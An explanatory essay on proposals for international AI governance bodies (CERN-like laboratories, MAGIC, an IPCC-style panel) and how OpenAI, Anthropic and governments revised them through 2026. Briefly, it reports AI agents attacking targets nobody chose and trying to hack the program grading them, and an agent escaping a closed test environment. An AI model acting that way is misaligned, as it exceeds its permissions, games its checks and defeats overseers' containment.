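People who wanted a CERN for AI had at least three kinds of laboratory in mind. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that such a centre could have different technical aims, which would determine its cost and how dangerous its work would be.

A laboratory for safety research would be the same as the AI Safety Project. Chatham House thought it would need privileged access to the companies' best models and the data behind them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), cites a more basic objection from Kaushik and Korda. They argue that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, to build an atomic bomb, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve. This is a good argument against a crash programme with a deadline, but a weaker one against a laboratory,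 since CERN's physicists don't all work on one question either.

Money is a bigger problem for a laboratory that builds frontier models, like the one LAION petitioned for in March 2023. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations to train, about 20,000 times as many as GPT-2, according to figures in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). As training costs rise, universities, start-ups and open-source groups can't compete without a very rich partner. The paper proposes that the US and its allies pool their money with companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* puts the cost of a world-class European developer at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about a third of the EU's seven-year research fund.

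Supporters say that a joint laboratory could replace several competing ones and would be easier to secure. Brundage, the OpenAI co-author of the July paper, later came to favor a version of the idea, though he was not sure it was the right overall plan. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compared AI development to a world where people can't or won't team up, so one person has to put up each building alone, without all the necessary skills. If the companies carry on as before, a new public laboratory is simply one more competitor. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for putting the effort into binding "red lines" and an IAEA-type body to uphold them, which already have more political support.

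A laboratory for public-benefit uses would apply AI to medicine, clean energy or development goals. Maas and Villalobos trace one such plan to Kemp and colleagues, who wanted a UN AI Research Organization. Much of this work could use specialized systems, which are cheaper and less risky than frontier models. The laboratory would help people whom the market neglects, but it wouldn't make other developers' frontier models safer.

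### A single laboratory with a monopoly

The strictest design of 2023 was a single secure international facility, modelled on CERN, with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed it in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published in October. They thought inspecting a finished model would be too late, because dangerous abilities might appear during training. *Taking control* (2023), published the same month, also called for MAGIC and a global cap on compute.

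Member countries would order cloud companies to block any training run above a set size. They would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that runs above a "Frontier Threshold" should need close national oversight and that runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" should be illegal by default.

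They suggested a threshold of 10^24 operations for the ban, the same number that Trager and colleagues had used as an example of when to require a licence. Training GPT-4 had already taken about twenty times as much. With the H100s from the earlier example, 290 chips would reach the limit in a hundred days. So the ban would have covered models that several companies could already build, as well as the superintelligence that worried OpenAI. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would have remained legal.

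Inside MAGIC, researchers would start with models at about GPT-4's level and try to make them provably safe. They would move on to slightly more capable models only if they succeeded, and would stop if they couldn't prove a model safe. The computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific breakthroughs. Singapore was one suggestion for the site because it has good relations with both the US and China.

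Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. They had little evidence that safer designs were possible. Putting safety research in one place could slow it down, so they considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to guard. The ban would be more effective if every country joined, but admitting scientists from all of them would make leaks more likely. They therefore proposed opening the treaty to every country while restricting access to the most sensitive research. They also accepted that governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit.

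They did not discuss political feasibility, except to suggest that the US and a few other countries could begin with bans of their own. They cited precedents, chiefly the Montreal Protocol, under which the world phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry could replace those chemicals with others that did the same job, whereas MAGIC would ask companies to give up their most valuable product before a safe version existed.

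The idea of a monopoly goes back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the US proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Maas and Villalobos mention an earlier, similar scheme for AI by Daniel Dewey, who admitted that it might be politically intractable. They also report Howard's objection that centralized control in general would favour the leading companies and anyone willing to steal a model. MAGIC would avoid part of this problem by taking frontier work away from companies. But it would still put all of the most powerful AI in one building, and whoever controlled it would have no competitor to hold them back.

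### The International Panel on AI Safety

Two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt made a much milder proposal in the *Financial Times*. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running an AI start-up, Inflection, and Schmidt was a former head of Google. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS). They argued that politicians could not regulate a technology they didn't understand. The panel would tell politicians what models exist, what those models can do, and where they might be in three years.

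*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), published on 27 October, set out the principles for such a panel. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The panel would assess evidence and develop benchmarks but would have no power to regulate or make policy. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing details. The proposal left open who would pay for the panel and how to get enough countries to take part.

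The panel would depend heavily on those companies. Climate scientists can measure the temperature without help from oil companies, but only the developer knows what is in an unreleased model. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted panel would encourage companies to share information. Where companies didn't, the panel would rely on public information. Its work could still be useful to a government with no experts of its own, but it would miss the unreleased systems that matter most for an early warning.

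Critics also thought a panel as slow as the IPCC would not suit AI, and that it was too early for one. Maas and Villalobos cite Roberts, who pointed out that almost two decades of international climate assessments preceded the IPCC. Ho and colleagues thought the pace of AI might call for nimbler, less formal panels. Kemp and colleagues had suggested a compromise: a full assessment every three years, and quick reports on urgent questions in between.

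IPAIS would probably be faster than the IPCC, because computer scientists would run it instead of diplomats. But governments wouldn't approve its reports line by line, as they do the IPCC's, so a government that disliked a report could ignore it. A timely report that some governments ignore still seems better than an agreed one about last year's models, but it would not create the shared view of the danger that Ian Stewart thought had to come before an inspectorate.

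### Seven functions

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them by function. José Jaime Villalobos also co-wrote the IAIO design. The table sorts the main proposals of 2023 by the same seven functions. It adds IPAIS, and it lists MAGIC three times because MAGIC would do research, enforce a ban and share benefits.

| Function | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Ho and colleagues' Commission on Frontier AI; IPAIS |
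| Building political consensus and setting norms | Marcus and Reuel's International Agency for AI |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization; Trager and colleagues' IAIO |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | OpenAI's IAEA-style authority; the Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance; MAGIC |
| Keeping relations stable and responding to emergencies | Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board |
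| Joint research | Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project; LAION's supercomputing centre; MAGIC |
| Distributing benefits and access | Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative; MAGIC |

Few people had planned for emergencies. Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board that would coordinate national regulators and could block uploads of highly dangerous open models. Maas and Villalobos warned that a response after a model's release might come too late.

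They found most of the 49 proposals vague about the features an institution would need in order to work. They also thought that people who drew on organizations founded decades ago underestimated how much diplomacy had changed. Governments now often prefer adapting an existing body to creating a new one, and the US had been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge and divide the work, rather than a single one.

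## What became of the proposals from 2024 to December 2026

### OpenAI's later versions

In July 2024 Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that a body like the IAEA was only one option. He wanted a US-led coalition of like-minded countries, so that democracies would shape the technology ahead of authoritarian governments. The coalition might link the new AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models), or it might copy ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's domain names. In May 2025, two years after asking the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead.

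OpenAI became more cautious as its models got better at AI research. In recommendations from late 2025, it asked whether the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. At the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman said again that the world might need something like the IAEA. On 13 May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, backed a US-led body that would include China, the main country the 2024 coalition was supposed to outcompete.

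Altman and Pachocki (2026) went further in *Built for broad benefit*, a plan of 8 June, writing that there should "ultimately" be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI projects. Jakub Pachocki had succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. One of the organization's goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when safety work falls behind. This is closer to the 2023 post's yearly limit on capability than to its inspectorate, and the plan doesn't mention inspections. The first goal the plan lists for OpenAI itself is an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki argued that they need such systems to make enough progress on alignment, but the systems would also speed up the development that the organization is meant to let the world slow.

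OpenAI also published a blueprint for American law that June, arguing that the US was well placed to shape global governance because its government has classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in weapons that no company can match. Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the safety institutes, would evaluate the most capable models. But its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Yet within the same month OpenAI also called for a world body that could help slow the whole field.

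Altman raised the subject at the G7 meeting on 17 June and in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. By September the company had a more concrete reason for concern, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Pachocki published an essay soon afterwards. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes it as saying that OpenAI would hold back on its own where necessary, but that only wider measures, including international coordination, could enforce safety commitments across the field.

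In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory safety rules in the US and compatible international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". The American rules would cover only the few rich frontier laboratories. The 2023 post had also proposed exempting small developers, but Lehane now wanted the binding rules immediately. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support, and attributed the change to the recent jump in model capabilities.

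Twelve days later the international part had become much weaker. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked the US to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. These "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt them, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reported. The standards would cover three subjects:

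- how to measure progress towards RSI, including how much of a company's research AI already does by itself;
- which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by people;
- how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

OpenAI pointed to aviation as a field where countries share standards without giving up national authority. It left out the penalties, which Trager and colleagues had imitated in their 2023 design, that countries face in aviation if they fall short. Without them, a country could ignore the standards without losing anything. Shared measurements would still be useful, since no government can enforce a limit on automated research until it can measure it.

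On 23 September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for international standards, quick incident reporting and secure channels for companies and governments to share news of safety problems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. ABC News also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had each released new models in the week or so since their leaders began calling for a slower pace.

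### A limit on intelligence

The most ambitious version since 2023 came on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its first principle is that such limits should exist but can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*. The second principle is that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each new capability threshold.

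In 2023 OpenAI had suggested a yearly limit on capability without saying how to measure it. Now it had a candidate, perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N over a text of N words, its perplexity is

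(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The perplexity is 4 if the probability is 1/4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, provided that everyone uses the same unseen text and counts words in the same way. As the basis for a limit, it has two problems. A company that wants to stay under the limit could submit a weaker version of its model, so someone would have to check that the tested model is the company's strongest. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains from tools or from more time to reason, and those gains had already undermined compute thresholds. OpenAI wanted the first threshold to depend instead on whether people can still monitor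 what models do.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh on the second principle, which would stop a developer without adequate safeguards. But the developer would judge its own safeguards unless somebody else had the job, and OpenAI named nobody. OpenAI did report that it had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

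The table compares the main versions with the post of 2023.

| Version | Leader | Members | Powers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 post | Not stated | Not stated; covers every project above a threshold | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment | Yes, after a voluntary start |
| July 2024 article | United States | Like-minded countries | Set common norms | Left open |
| 8 June 2026 plan | Not stated | The leading AI projects | Coordinate action, including a slowdown | Not stated |
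| 9 September 2026 post | United States, after passing its own law | Not stated | Set standards for when to slow or stop | In the US, yes; elsewhere left open |
| 21 September 2026 post | United States, through CAISI | Countries with AI safety institutes, to begin with | Write standards for measurement, oversight and incident reports | No; each government decides |
| 30 November 2026 post | Not stated | Every frontier laboratory | Limit capability; require safeguards at each threshold | No enforcer or penalty named |

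None of the later versions gives an international body the right to inspect a laboratory. In 2026 OpenAI proposed weaker institutions than it had in 2023, although it described the danger as much closer.

### The other laboratories

In interviews in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a CERN-like collaboration on the last steps towards AGI, an IAEA-like body to watch for unsafe projects, and some form of UN-like supervision of both by many countries. Researchers from his company had helped to set out a similar division of labour in 2023.

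Laboratory staff issued their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Constantin counts 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. They included Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a rival laboratory. Altman and Brockman published their own call for limits that November, so all three men who wrote the 2023 post were still asking for limits on frontier AI in 2026.

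Anthropic asked for more government power than OpenAI did. In June 2026 it called for the world to have the option of a pause. Its plan for American law would let the government block a deployment, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, contrasted with OpenAI's evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the company had until then mostly asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, because nothing stronger seemed possible, and that these were "not enough".

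In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. In a message quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman replied that OpenAI would take the first step too.

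These embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent to IAEA inspectors in any of the 2026 proposals. In one respect they would see more than inspectors do, because they would be in the laboratory during training and could watch how the company makes its decisions. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the law requires bank supervisors to be there, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave.

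Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, objected to leaving the matter to the companies at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. The Brookings Institution similarly argued that the companies' offer to cooperate needs enforcement behind it. Both objections apply even if every chief executive is sincere, because a voluntary promise is hardest to keep when a competitor pulls ahead.

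Amodei moved some way towards that view. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and measures to pace the frontier. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, Amodei wanted the law to be a minimum that states could exceed and did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In the meantime, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. Mowshowitz agreed about the states and the lawsuits but thought even Anthropic's best practices were "woefully inadequate".

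A national law would be easier to enforce than a treaty, and most of the leading companies are American. But it wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories, and Amodei relied on export controls and talks between governments for those.

### What exists of each type

Scientific panels have made the most progress, and two now exist. Governments at the Bletchley summit, which Sunak hosted in November 2023, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have nominated advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. Kemp and colleagues had suggested a similar mix of full and quick assessments. The experts control the text, so governments don't have to approve it line by line. The US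 withheld its support from the second edition.

The UN General Assembly created the other panel in August 2025. Its 40 experts are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI without recommending policy, and its remit excludes military uses. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, only the US and Paraguay voted against them. Governments discuss the panel's work at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Unlike Bengio's report, the panel has a permanent place in the UN system. Neither panel can make a company show it an unreleased model, and the lack of that power was also the main weakness of Suleyman and Schmidt's proposal.

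Europe has adopted the name "CERN for AI" but has only partly built such an institution. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, the number LAION had petitioned for. The Commission described the partnership behind them as akin to a CERN for AI. But the gigafactories are public-private ventures that rent computing power to companies and researchers, whereas CERN's members run one shared scientific programme. In November 2025 the Commission also launched RAISE, a "virtual institute" that pools computing, data and funding for scientists who use AI. Its pilot phase has €107 million, roughly a third of one per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations thought a world-class European developer would cost. RAISE is closer to the public-benefit type of CERN for AI than to a laboratory for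 frontier models or safety research.

No inspectorate exists, and the nearest thing to one is the network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Constantin lists institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, and the US takes part through CAISI. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In late 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". They have built some of the expertise that an IAEA for AI would need, but the network can't enter a data centre, demand a model or report anyone to the Security Council. The British and American institutes test models before release only with the developer's agreement.

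The EU's AI Act goes further. It lets the Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These are real inspection powers, but they depend on access to the European market. The danger of recursive self-improvement would first appear in companies' own research, and a company that keeps its most capable model for that research may never sell it in Europe.

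### Governments

The largest obstacle is the American government. On 22 September 2026, one day before Altman spoke at the UN, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the US "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. ABC News quotes him as saying that the US was well ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier.

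OpenAI had asked the US government to lead. In *Keeping America out in front on AI*, OpenAI starts its case for American leadership with national law, arguing that the US needs "a strong national foundation to build from". Voluntary technical standards written by CAISI are hard to describe as global regulation, since no country has to adopt them. But they may be about as much as the Trump administration would accept, which could explain why the September version was so mild.

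The administration has been open to some cooperation, however. In September Washington was exploring a hotline with China for AI emergencies, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House that week, and Amodei later praised the administration for taking steps to set up the hotline. He also wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, which few of the 2023 designs had covered, and it does not require either country to open its laboratories to the other.

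In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Beijing has presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits and help developing countries build their own capacity, so it resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative of Ho and colleagues more than an inspectorate. China also supports a central role for the UN. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, asked whether Beijing would trust the US to define standards for everyone, and Washington is no more likely to accept standards from an organization in Shanghai.

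Britain is trying to get both into one agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said in September 2026 that governments should take the biggest decisions about AI, and planned to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to promote common rules (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries must urgently agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute supplied part of the argument, saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

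The proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The G20 suits this better than Sunak's Western coalition of 2023 did, because the US and China are both members. But the G20 has no inspectors and cannot make binding law. It also works by consensus, so Burnham would need Trump's agreement even for a declaration. The independent checks are the part Washington is most likely to see as global regulation.
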